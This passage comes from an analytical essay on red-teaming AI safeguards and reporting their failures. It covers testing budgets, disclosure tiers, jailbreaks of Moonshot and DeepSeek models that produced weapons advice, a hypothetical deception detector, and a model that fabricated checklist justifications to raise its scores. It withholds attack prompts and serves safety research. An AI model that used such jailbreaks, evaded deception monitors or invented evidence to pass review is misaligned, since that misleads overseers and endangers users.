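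Automated tests also cover only the parts of a product they are connected to. A test that sends prompts to a filter and records the results can't show that the surrounding software keeps sending text after the filter flags a problem. Some of the most productive testing may combine people and programs, as it did when experts broke the third version of Anthropic's filters.

### Reporting a limited budget

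Most researchers can't spend 4,720 hours on testing, but they can report how much they did. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is a good example in most respects. It gives the number of candidates each attack tried and states that one important comparison comes from a single run because of the cost. When 300 attacks on all seven defences together failed on one model, it reports that no successful attack was found within the stated search budget, and explicitly does not call this a failure rate of zero.

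The paper doesn't explicitly identify which of the seven defences the researchers couldn't test fully adaptively within their budget. The guard model fits best, because running it on every candidate would have exceeded that budget. The search ran it only at intervals, on the most promising candidates so far. An attacker with more computing power could have run it on every candidate, so the guard's low failure rate under this attack may partly reflect the budget. A sentence naming the defence, the missing test and its likely cost would have made this much clearer.

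### Who can afford it

If journals or regulators required this kind of testing for every new method, rich laboratories would have a large advantage. Anthropic can offer prizes, provide a model and assign staff to check the results, while a university group might have one student and a small computing grant. Navaie, who proposes demanding standards for safety research, accepts that they could entrench organisations that already have computing power, evaluators and private models. If only one laboratory adopts the standards, it also takes on the extra work and expense while its competitors move faster.

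Heavy red-teaming requirements could also slow early research. Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, and testers later found serious failures in its successors. Researchers still learned enough from these versions to build better ones. If they had needed to show the first version was nearly unbreakable before publishing it, others would have waited much longer to learn from it. Requiring researchers to test a method and report its failures is less restrictive than requiring the method to pass, but two months of testing is still a long delay for an idea that may not work.

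Navaie's answer is to make the duty depend on the claim, using four tiers:

| Tier | Type of claim | Minimum duties |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental claims that steer research | Plan the analysis in advance, report all results, provide materials for replication |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | Get an adversarial check or independent replication, publish a red-team report, audit the uncertainties |
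| T3 | Claims used to justify deployment or governance decisions | Follow all eight principles of Navaie's code, unless a documented exception applies for dangerous information |

This would help exploratory work a lot, because a researcher with an idea for a new probe would have to do very little at T0 and could publish ordinary experiments at T1 without hiring a red team.

Tiering helps less with methods whose whole purpose is safety. A student who builds a filter for weapon instructions and writes that it reduces catastrophic risk is already at T2 in their first paper. They could stay at T1 by claiming only that the filter blocked 480 of 500 listed prompts. That claim would often be more accurate, so the tiers give authors a good reason to be modest. But other people may then cite the paper as evidence that the filter is safe to deploy, and somebody has to notice that their claim is two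 tiers higher.

Authors could also choose a low tier to save money. Navaie suggests picking some T2 and T3 claims by lottery for independent checks, and argues that this stops laboratories from presenting their strongest claims as lower-tier ones. As described, though, the lottery covers only claims labelled T2 or T3, so a T2 claim labelled T1 would never enter it. To catch this, reviewers would have to assign the tier themselves, based on what the abstract and conclusions lead readers to believe.

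The tiers don't set a minimum amount of testing, either. A T2 red-team report could cover ten hours of testing or a thousand. This flexibility keeps the required effort manageable, but readers will still need the number of hours and attempts to judge the report's value.

Navaie also suggests sharing the cost. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute important claims, and provide shared test tools and computing credits. A funder with a $10 million safety research budget would reserve $500,000 to $1 million. At $100 an hour, that would pay for one or two exercises the size of Anthropic's bounty, or 50 to 100 tests of 100 hours each. The smaller tests seem better for new methods, because many new methods have failures that a competent outsider would find quickly.

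In the layered-safeguards study, two academics tested seven defences on small public models and found the guard model's biggest weakness with a search of only about 24 candidates per request. Showing that a method fails usually takes much less effort than giving good evidence that it is hard to break. A university group can therefore often afford a useful search for failures, even if it can't support a strong claim of safety. The evidence for such a claim matters most at T3, where the organisation that wants to deploy the method can usually pay for it.

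If one shared red team tests every method, developers will learn what it looks for, and the team will overlook the same kinds of flaws in all of them. Outsiders also can't test a method on a private model unless the company gives them access, however much money they have. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that nobody has yet shown to improve research, so it is too early to say how much the tiers would reduce the burden. Journals could start by requiring every paper to state its testing budget, which would take authors almost no effort.

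## Why some failure cases are not made public

A developer that finds failures has to decide what to publish. Suppose a filter let weapon instructions through in 12 of 500 tests. The full record contains the 12 prompts and answers, along with the failure rate, the type of weapon, what the testers knew about the filter and whether anyone has fixed it. Good reasons for secrecy usually apply only to the prompts and answers, so a developer can often withhold that dangerous material and still report the failure.

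### Working attacks and dangerous answers

The main danger in publishing a failure case is that people can copy it. A skilled tester may need days to find a prompt that gets past a good filter, but anyone can then paste it into a chat window. Testers therefore have good reason to withhold the prompt, and any description precise enough to reconstruct it from, for as long as it works on a system that people use. They can nearly always publish the failure rate, the number of attempts, the hours of work and the access they needed, because these details don't reveal the prompt.

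Deciding how much to say about the type of attack is harder. Reporting that a filter fails on some long documents warns users, but it also gives attackers a place to start. If attackers would have tried long documents anyway, the report gives them little help. But when the weakness is new and surprising, the type of attack may be most of the discovery, so testers should probably describe it more broadly until someone repairs the filter.

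Some answers, such as accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, are just as harmful after developers train a filter to block them. Testers should keep these answers private permanently, along with any grading notes that show which answers were right. They can still publish the subject area, the number of questions and an outside expert's judgment of whether the answers would have helped anyone. Readers need that judgment because a model can discuss a forbidden topic at length and get it wrong.

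### Privacy, contracts and legal risk

In late 2023, outside researchers found a flaw that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 output fragments of personal information from its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a repost of a Wired article, the team worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before revealing it. The fix made the flaw safe to discuss, but the personal details were still private. Researchers should leave such details out permanently and report how many answers contained them and what kinds they were. They also have to be careful when describing very small groups, since a phrase like "one patient at this clinic" may identify someone without a name.

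Contracts can restrict what testers with special access to a model are allowed to publish. A company may reasonably want to protect the examples it used to train a filter, or the details of how its monitors work. Publishing a failure rate reveals almost nothing about either, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold one. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. If a contract forbids testers to publish a result, they can try to negotiate the right to disclose that restriction. Navaie also wants authors to disclose any access to models, computing power or test software that outsiders don't have, so that readers know which results would be hard for others to check.

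Legal risk can deter both outsiders and companies from disclosing failures. Outsiders who probe a commercial model may be breaking its terms of service, so a well-meaning tester might lose an account or face a legal claim, and may decide to tell nobody. A company has to worry that a detailed admission will become evidence in a lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI. It can fairly withhold legal advice and guesses about fault until an investigation ends, but it has a much weaker case for withholding what happened, when, and how often.

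Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, protecting a reputation benefits only the developer, and it doesn't justify withholding any part of a failure case. It probably still has a lot of influence, since many of the researchers Smith and colleagues interviewed feared that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. People who withhold results out of embarrassment are likely to give a more respectable reason. For example, a company embarrassed by a 40% failure rate could call the whole report hazardous when only the prompts are.

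### Tests that lose their value

Language models learn from text that developers collect from the web, so a published test may end up in the training data of later models. A model could then learn to refuse the exact questions in the test but still answer reworded versions. This is a good reason to keep some test questions private. Testers can still publish the number of questions, the topics, the scores and a few examples that they no longer plan to use.

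Governments are also setting up secret tests. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the West Point military academy's counter-terrorism centre, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". Classification should keep the test questions out of training data, but the public then has to trust whoever runs the test.

A tester can also easily change a private test between testing one model and the next without anyone noticing. For published material, Navaie suggests that authors publish a *hash* of each important file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody edits it. This would help with private tests too. A tester could publish the hash of a test set now and the questions when they retire it, and anyone could then check that the questions had not changed.

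### Telling the developer first

An unfixed flaw is only a temporary reason for secrecy. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder privately reports the flaw to whoever can fix it, usually sets a deadline, and publishes once the fix is ready or the deadline has passed. Until then, the finder can often reveal that a serious flaw exists and when they reported it.

In software security, researchers commonly give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A deadline is useful because secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the flaw. If an attacker had a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance over 90 days would be about 60%. A deadline also gives the developer more reason to hurry.

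Cybersecurity researchers have developed the practice of reporting flaws over three decades, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting system for AI flaws. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors now have to adopt policies for receiving such reports. The practice is harder to apply to AI models because there is no clear line between a model with a flaw and one without it. Suppose a prompt worked in 40 of every 100 attempts before a repair and works in two afterwards. The developer might consider the flaw fixed, but an attacker who can keep trying would probably still succeed. The developer and the person reporting the flaw therefore need to agree on a failure rate that counts as fixed.

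Many companies haven't made clear whether they want reports of AI vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study, classified 264 AI vendors by their disclosure policies. Only 46 (17%) acknowledged AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure programmes and took steps to encourage reports, and some of those offered no reward. The most common approach was to leave an older policy unchanged. Others explicitly excluded AI vulnerabilities or had published no policy.

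Leaving a jailbreak unreported is a waste, because companies can usually fix it once they know about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that regularly finds such flaws, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in a better system.

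### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, more than 30 AI researchers, including some who had found the GPT-3.5 flaw, proposed a reporting system for general-purpose AI. The lead author was Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" broadly. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* gives invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging as examples. It also argues that companies' own teams and approved contractors have missed too many problems.

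The proposal has three parts, which MIT News summarises:

- Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow a set of good-faith guidelines.
- Large AI companies would provide the infrastructure for outsiders to disclose flaws, and give them permission to probe the models.
- Providers would have a way to share flaws with one another.

Permission to test models would reduce the legal risk for outside researchers. Sharing reports among companies matters because a flaw in one company's model may exist in others too, and a researcher who reports it only to the first company leaves the rest exposed. A standard report form should also make it easier to separate what the public can read from what only the developer should see. But a reporting system can't make a company respond to reports, or publish anything after fixing the flaw.

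Part of the proposal now exists as software. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to send a single report to everyone who needs to see it. At its launch in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its usefulness depends mostly on how many more organisations join.

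### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found in July 2026 that it could get two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. According to Mindgard's account in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), bdnews24's summary of a BBC report, Mindgard e-mailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment in September.

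Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It has also begun an internal review. The available reports don't explain why Moonshot took so long to reply. The e-mails might have gone to an address that nobody was reading, which would be a failure of the reporting channel and not necessarily an attempt to hide anything.

Mindgard waited 47 days before publishing, about half the usual 90. But it withheld key details of its method, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian summary of the BBC report, so publishing early was less risky. The same summary notes that Mindgard didn't show whether the models' answers would work in practice. The finding is therefore good evidence that the safeguard failed, but much weaker evidence that the models could help someone build a weapon.

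In its e-mail to Mindgard, Moonshot said that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in internal tests. Such a rate may mean little, as a second case shows. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for harmful help, but when they used any of three attacks, it complied in 98–100% of cases in every area they tested, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer who published only the refusal rate for direct requests would be accurate but would give users a very misleading picture.

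Someone had shared one of the three attacks on social media when DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, was current. It worked unchanged on the new model, with a 100% success rate. DeepSeek may not have known about the attack, or may have tried to fix the weakness and failed. Either way, publication had given attackers a tool but had not led to a fix. Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they tried, which is a real gap in their report, though the number is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

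DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them. The developers can improve the versions they host and the models they release next, but they can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI therefore tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. For DeepSeek, it published the success rates and a general account of the attacks, but not the prompts.

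### The dispute over openness

The best argument for publishing failures is that other people make decisions based on how safe they think a system is. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that alignment work can create a "false sense of security", in which people skip precautions because they wrongly believe the risk is low. A business that tried only direct requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have seen the model refuse every one, and might have decided it didn't need its own filter. Publication also helps other researchers. Because RMU's developers had released both the method and a finished model, Łucki and colleagues could show that the method left dangerous knowledge in the weights.

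Publicity can also pressure an unresponsive developer. The Moonshot case fits this, but it is only one case, and the details come from the firm that found the flaw. It also isn't evidence for publishing working attacks, since Moonshot responded after a journalist's inquiry, while the key details were still private.

The best argument against publishing details of a failure is that attackers can use them immediately, while a repair takes time and may never reach everyone. Details are most worth withholding when the safeguard is otherwise strong, because publishing them then saves attackers the most work. In the DeepSeek test, reusing an old public attack took about 15 minutes, while the two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes. Secrecy wouldn't have protected that model for long if a competent tester could break it in an afternoon. The most serious failures in Anthropic's filters each took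 testers 27 hours or more to find, so publishing one of them would have saved attackers far more time.

There is less evidence that published attacks have led to serious harm. Anthropic says it disrupted attempts to use one of its models to support the development of biological weapons, but this doesn't show that the people involved relied on published research. The absence of a known disaster isn't very reassuring, because an attack that produced only bad advice from one model could produce good advice from a later, more capable one.

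As a compromise, Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some risky findings only with groups working to reduce the risks, possibly through national AI safety institutes. They mainly mean alignment findings that could also speed up the development of more powerful AI, but the same arrangement would suit attack details. The groups could then check the work and develop fixes. However, whoever chooses the groups might leave out the critics most likely to find a mistake.

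People who want failure cases published and people who want them withheld are mostly arguing about different parts of a failure case. Users need to know that a safeguard fails, how often and under what conditions. Attackers have little use for the failure rate and need the prompt, which users rarely need. Open-weight models are the hardest case because a complete repair may never be possible. Publishing the outcome seems right there, since people still have to decide whether to use the model, but a permanent flaw is a reason to be more careful with the working attack.

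### Navaie's disclosure levels

Navaie's proposed code of research practice turns this compromise into four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows it, test software, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details, and a logged reason for the redactions |
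| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept rules on disclosure |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

Researchers could disclose a single failure case at several levels. For the filter that failed 12 times in 500, they could publish the failure rate at L0 and a description of the test without the prompts at L1. They could give the prompts to an outside re-tester at L2 and release them to everyone at L3 after the repair, but they would keep the dangerous answers private throughout.

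Each restriction would be reviewed by a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge was proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Claims used to justify deployment would require a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the ethics boards that review medical research.

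The committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
3. whether redaction, combining results or controlled access would reduce the danger
4. which disclosure level applies
5. a date or condition for considering wider release

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log entry would give the level, the types of material withheld, the basic reason, who may have access, the re-evaluation date or condition, and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, its continuation past the re-evaluation date, or the committee's independence. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have to be people who took no part in the first decision.

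### Hiding embarrassment behind a hazard

This procedure would make it harder to use "information hazard" as an excuse. A researcher who wanted to hide a 40% failure rate would have to explain in writing how somebody could misuse that number. At least two other people would have to sign the explanation, and few experts would sign one that was obviously implausible. The re-evaluation date would also keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, as long as somebody carried out the re-evaluation.

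But the procedure has several gaps. The lead researcher, who may be the person most embarrassed by the result, sits on the committee, and Navaie doesn't say who chooses the other members. The committee may also set a condition instead of a date, and a condition such as "once protections exist" might never be met for a model that people have already downloaded. Someone who wants to challenge a restriction can read the basic reason for it but can't see the material, so they may struggle to show that the committee exaggerated the danger.

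Trade secrets don't fit the form. Navaie intends the four levels to cover commercial confidentiality as well as dangerous information, but the form's questions cover only misuse and harm. A company with a genuine trade secret would have no good answer to the first question and might be tempted to invent a hazard. A separate form for commercial restrictions would make it easier to answer honestly.

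Navaie requires a red-team report to include the threat model, the limits on the attacks, the criteria for success and a public summary. The failure rate and the number of attempts are not required, although the code's scoring system rewards clear reporting of successes and failures. An author could therefore fill in every required field and still leave out both figures. The simplest improvement would be to make them public by default, with a separate written reason if the committee withholds either.

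The biggest gap is that a review begins only when someone asks to withhold something. An author who never mentions a failed test creates no log entry, and readers can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. Navaie's random audits wouldn't necessarily catch this, because they check a paper against the material its authors say exists. As in Dye's model, silence works best for authors when nobody knows whether there was a test. The code's separate requirement to register a study or write an analysis plan in advance would help, because anyone who could see the plan would notice a planned test with no result and no log entry. But authors could still hide tests they added later.

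### What the law lets developers redact

According to CTC Sentinel, developers have no obligation to publish the results of their safety tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, creates a limited obligation for the largest developers. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

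This resembles Navaie's public log but lacks its named reviewers, re-evaluation date and right to a second review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also permits redactions.

The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office unredacted model reports, unless national security law requires redactions. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to list publicly what they removed.

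Companies can't withhold information in California or the EU just because it is embarrassing, but they have some room to interpret the terms "trade secrets" and "sensitive commercial information". A regulator with the full text can check whether a company has interpreted them too broadly. The public mostly can't, although California requires companies to give a reason, which shows people what to ask about.

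Failures that happen after release are kept more secret. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but exempts those reports from its public-records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises the incidents, so the public will learn something about what went wrong but not which developers' safeguards failed.

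## How to document where a method fails

A failure report should give readers the eleven pieces of information they need to judge a method's failures for themselves: the claim, what counts as a failure, the threat model, who searched and how hard, when they stopped, every condition they tested, how severe the failures were, how the authors chose their examples, what they fixed, what they withheld, and the version and date. Most of these take a sentence or less.

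### An invented detector

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a detector flags an answer as deceptive when a probe's score for it passes a threshold. The developers test the detector on 200 deceptive answers in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Deceptive answers missed | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False health information | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% |
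| False product information | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |
| False reports on coding tasks | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 1.1–5.7% |
| False statements in long conversations | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| True statements that mislead by omission | 78 of 200 | 39% | 32.5–45.9% |

The detector misses 100 of the 1,000 answers, an overall failure rate of 10%, but in the worst condition the rate is 39%. If researchers leave that condition out, they can report 22 failures in 800 cases, or 2.75%, with a confidence interval of 1.8–4.1%. Because the interval is narrow and correctly calculated, readers are even less likely to suspect that a condition is missing.

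The 10% can mislead people too, because it depends on the developers' decision to test equal numbers of each kind of answer. If omissions made up 1% of the deceptive answers in real use, the detector would miss about 3% overall. If they made up half, it would miss about 21%. If someone can choose how to deceive, 39% is the most relevant figure. Readers who have all five rates can work out the average for their own situation.

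Reporting only the worst condition would exaggerate the problem if all the conditions were equally difficult. With a true failure rate of 3% everywhere, the worst of five conditions would have about nine misses on average, or 4.5%, by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain 78 misses.

### What the detector is supposed to do

The claim that a detector "detects deception" is too vague to test. The developers could instead claim that it flags English answers from one named model that contain a statement the model knows to be false. Stating the scope stops readers from assuming that the detector works on other models or languages. The narrower claim also excludes deception by omission, which is suspicious if the developers narrowed it only after seeing the 78 misses. A report should therefore give both the original claim and the final one.

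Next, the report has to define a failure. Here it is a deceptive answer that the detector doesn't flag. By that definition, a detector that flags everything never fails, so readers also need the number of false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 30 of 1,000 honest answers, or 3%, and 1% of answers in real use are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, it will catch about 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 297 honest ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags will be correct. A reader who saw only the 10% failure rate might assume that a flagged answer is 90% likely to be deceptive.

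The threat model for this test is a model that deceives on instruction and doesn't try to evade the detector. Without this statement, readers may think the detector would also catch a model trained to evade it, which nobody tested.

### How hard the testers looked

The developers thought of the first four conditions themselves. A colleague who hadn't worked on the detector then spent 30 hours looking for weaknesses, with full access to the probe, and found the problem with omissions. The report should include all of this, along with any computing budget. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the developers found one major weakness because there was only one or because they stopped looking.

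The colleague's successful attempts don't belong in the table, because they all fooled the detector and would give a failure rate of 100%. The developers wrote 200 new omissions to measure how common the failure was. This approach is useful for most safety methods, with a search to find a weakness and a fresh test to measure it.

The developers fixed their stopping rule in advance, at 30 hours for the search and 200 cases for each condition. Stating the rule rules out the possibility that they stopped when the results looked good. If the true failure rate in a condition is 3%, a team that always tests 200 cases has about a 28% chance of seeing a rate of 2% or less. A team that checks after every 50 cases, and stops as soon as the rate is that low, has a 56% chance of stopping at the first check alone.

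The list of conditions should also include any that the developers abandoned, with the number of cases they completed and their reason for stopping. Some reasons are good, such as discovering that half of the "deceptive" answers were accidentally true, but readers should be able to judge the reason themselves.

### Severity and examples

A missed lie about the colour of a kettle matters less than a missed lie about a drug dose. The developers could write a severity scale before the test and have someone outside the team grade each miss by what might happen to a person who believed the answer. In the invented test, 70 of the 100 misses are minor, 27 are moderate and 3 could lead to serious injury. All three serious misses are in the health condition, which has the lowest failure rate. Someone who looked only at the rates would think the detector was safest to use for health.

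One participant in the interviews by Smith and colleagues reported that machine-learning researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" for the effects of limitations. A universal scale is probably impossible because a detector and a weapons filter can fail in very different ways, but a short scale for one kind of method is manageable.

Authors can choose examples at random or pick the worst ones. Random examples show what a typical failure looks like. If the developers print five misses chosen at random from the 100, about four will be omissions, but there is an 86% chance that none will be one of the three serious misses. The worst examples show how much damage the detector could allow, but a reader who saw only those would think that it mostly fails on health questions.

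Developers should publish both random and hand-picked examples of failures, and label which are which. They should fix the procedure for drawing the random ones before they see any results, for instance by announcing the random seed. Otherwise they can redraw until they like the sample. Developers who wanted a sample of five minor failures would need only about six draws on average to get one.

### After the test

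If the developers retrain the detector on the 78 missed omissions, it may catch 70 of them and still miss 50 of 200 new ones. A report that gives only the first result would make the problem look nearly solved. Readers also need the result on new omissions. They need results on the other four conditions too, because retraining can make a method worse at something it used to do well.

A list of withheld items, with the disclosure level and reason for each, keeps readers from assuming the published cases are the complete set. If the developers withheld nothing, they should say so.

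The version and date cover both the detector and the model it reads. Companies update their models often, and a probe trained on one version may not work on the next. Someone reading the paper a year later needs to know that the 2% might describe a combination that no longer exists.

### Two versions of the same paragraph

Here is how the authors might describe the detector's limitations if they reported selectively:

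> Our detector works on a range of deceptive answers and missed only 2.75% of them in our tests. As with any method, its performance may vary on subtler forms of deception, which we leave to future work.

Most readers wouldn't notice anything wrong with this. The weakness is the right one to mention, but "may vary" makes a measured failure sound like a possibility, and "future work" suggests that it hasn't been tested yet. Smith and colleagues cite Lingard and Watling's term for a similar habit, the "dismissal", in which researchers admit a limitation only to play it down.

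A systematic version could read:

> We tested the detector on 200 deceptive answers in each of five conditions, a number we fixed in advance. It missed 4 answers with false health information, 6 with false product information, 5 false reports on coding tasks, 7 false statements in long conversations, and 78 answers that misled by omission (39%). We added the last condition after a colleague with full access searched for weaknesses for 30 hours. The detector also flagged 30 of 1,000 honest answers. Three of the 100 misses, all in the health condition, could have led to serious injury. We print these three in the appendix, with five misses we drew at random. We tested version 1.2 on one model, in English, in March 2026, and have not retrained it since. We did not test a model that was trying to avoid detection. We withheld no cases.

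This is about 140 words, roughly the median length of a limitations section at the main language-processing conferences in 2025, so lack of space is a weak excuse for the selective version. The severity scale and the full search log can go in an appendix.

### What the NeurIPS checklist requires

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers that omit its checklist without reviewing them. In the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, authors answer each checklist question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and the conference publishes the final checklist with the paper.

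In two of the questions, authors have to confirm that the claims in their abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and that they discuss the limitations of their work. Under the guidelines, they should mention strong assumptions, conditions that affect performance, and whether they tested on only a few datasets or with only a few runs.

The selective paragraph supports an honest "Yes" to both questions. Its claims match the results it reports, and it discusses limitations. Neither question requires a list of every condition tested.

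One item in the 2024 checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) prints in full, comes closer. Under this item, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example on failed experiments that they left out. This is a good requirement, but it covers the amount of computing and not the results. Running a probe on 200 more answers takes almost no computing power, so authors could disclose the extra amount without giving anyone a reason to ask about it.

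NeurIPS also promises authors that it will tell reviewers to "not penalize honesty concerning limitations". The checklist from ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main language-processing conferences, contains the same promise. NeurIPS goes further by telling reviewers that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

These instructions address the fear of rejection that Smith and colleagues heard about in their interviews, but reviewers may not follow them. A reviewer can honestly believe they are penalising a paper for its 39% failure rate rather than for reporting it, but the effect on the authors is the same. A conference could test for this by giving some reviewers the selective version of a paper and others the systematic one, then comparing the scores. If the selective version scored higher, authors would be right to doubt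 that reviewers follow the instructions.

Authors could instead try to publish a failure as a separate paper. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for negative results, but the result has to be surprising, important and backed by deeper analysis. An experiment that simply didn't work isn't enough. This standard is reasonable for a conference paper, but it excludes most routine failures, so authors still need to report those in the paper that introduces the method.

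### The REAL ML worksheet

Researchers can use the REAL ML worksheet by Smith and colleagues to list each limitation with its type, its source, the alternatives they could have chosen and what people should know about it. The seven types include poor generalisation, sensitivity to small changes and vulnerability to misuse. The sources are unavoidable constraints, unforeseen challenges such as failed experiments, and the researchers' own decisions. Smith and colleagues estimate that the full set of activities takes at least an hour and 45 minutes.

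In one study, participants came up with more when they started from the sources. Those who saw the list of types too early tended to stick to its examples. Failure reports could have a similar problem, because authors may look only for the kinds of failure that a form mentions.

A researcher filling in the worksheet for the detector might write "misses deception by omission", classify it as a generalisation problem and list "train on omissions" as an alternative. They might then warn people not to use the detector on sales conversations. That is better than the selective paragraph, but the worksheet has no field for the 78 misses in 200 cases, the 30-hour search or the stopping rule. Smith and colleagues also let researchers judge how severe a limitation is, to avoid building their own biases into the tool.

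There is little evidence on how well the tool works. Only the four survey participants tried the near-final version on their own, on papers they were about to submit. All four felt better prepared to write about their papers' limitations. But they worked at the same institutions as Smith and colleagues or collaborated with people there. Nobody compared their finished sections with sections written without the tool.

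### Navaie's criteria

Navaie asks for much more. Three of the criteria in his code of practice apply directly to failure reports. To get the full score of 2:

- for full reporting, authors report failures and null results alongside successes, give enough detail for others to challenge them, and either specify their main outcomes in advance or explain why they chose them later
- for red-teaming, they state the threat model, use a systematic test with stated constraints, report successes and failures clearly, and release reproducible material or document why they can't
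- for uncertainty, they keep a register of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the method could fail, and describe the remaining risk and what evidence would prove them wrong

The last requirement would improve the detector's report. Its developers could write, for instance, that they will withdraw their claim if anyone finds a kind of false statement that the detector misses more than 10% of the time. Outsiders would then know what to look for.

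The table compares the three tools, using the 2024 NeurIPS checklist for error bars, compute and versions. A dash means the tool has no explicit item for that information.

| Field | NeurIPS checklist | REAL ML worksheet | Navaie's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Yes | Effect of each limitation on the claims | Yes |
| What counts as a failure | – | – | Yes |
| Threat model | – | Misuse in general | Yes |
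| Testers, access, time and budget | Computing | Constraints on time and resources | Special access, limits on attacks |
| Stopping rule | – | – | – |
| Every condition, with case numbers | Scope and error bars | – | All results, but not case numbers |
| Severity | – | Left to the authors | Remaining risk |
| Rule for choosing examples | – | – | – |
| Fixes and re-tests | – | Steps taken to reduce the impact | Public corrections |
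| Withheld items | Data and code | Data and code | Yes |
| Version and date | Versions of existing models, data and code | – | Version |

None of the three calls for a stopping rule or a rule for choosing examples, although both are easy to state and to abuse. STREAM covers some of the missing details, but only for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons.

Navaie's scorers may use only the paper and the material its authors link to, so they can't see a condition that the authors left out. Adding more criteria wouldn't solve this. The selective paper would probably score 1 for full reporting, because it mentions a limitation. If its authors also listed the 22 misses and claimed to have planned the four conditions in advance, it might score 2.

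### When a checklist becomes a ritual

Authors can fill in every field of a failure report without having looked hard for failures. Compulsory limitations sections give some reason to worry about this, since nearly every paper now has one and most mainly list what the authors didn't test. Navaie accepts that people game targets once rewards are attached, and that they can keep up the form of a safety practice after its substance has gone.

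Goldberg and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when a program does the checking. Authors volunteered 234 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024 so that an assistant using GPT-4 could assess their checklists. Goldberg's team then had another language model rewrite the justifications, without changing the papers, and revise them over three rounds of feedback. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the model invented a description of the hardware or a web address for code that didn't exist, and the assistant accepted it.

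A human reviewer might have clicked on the link, but reviewers are busy. The experiment shows that a convincing justification is weak evidence of a careful paper.

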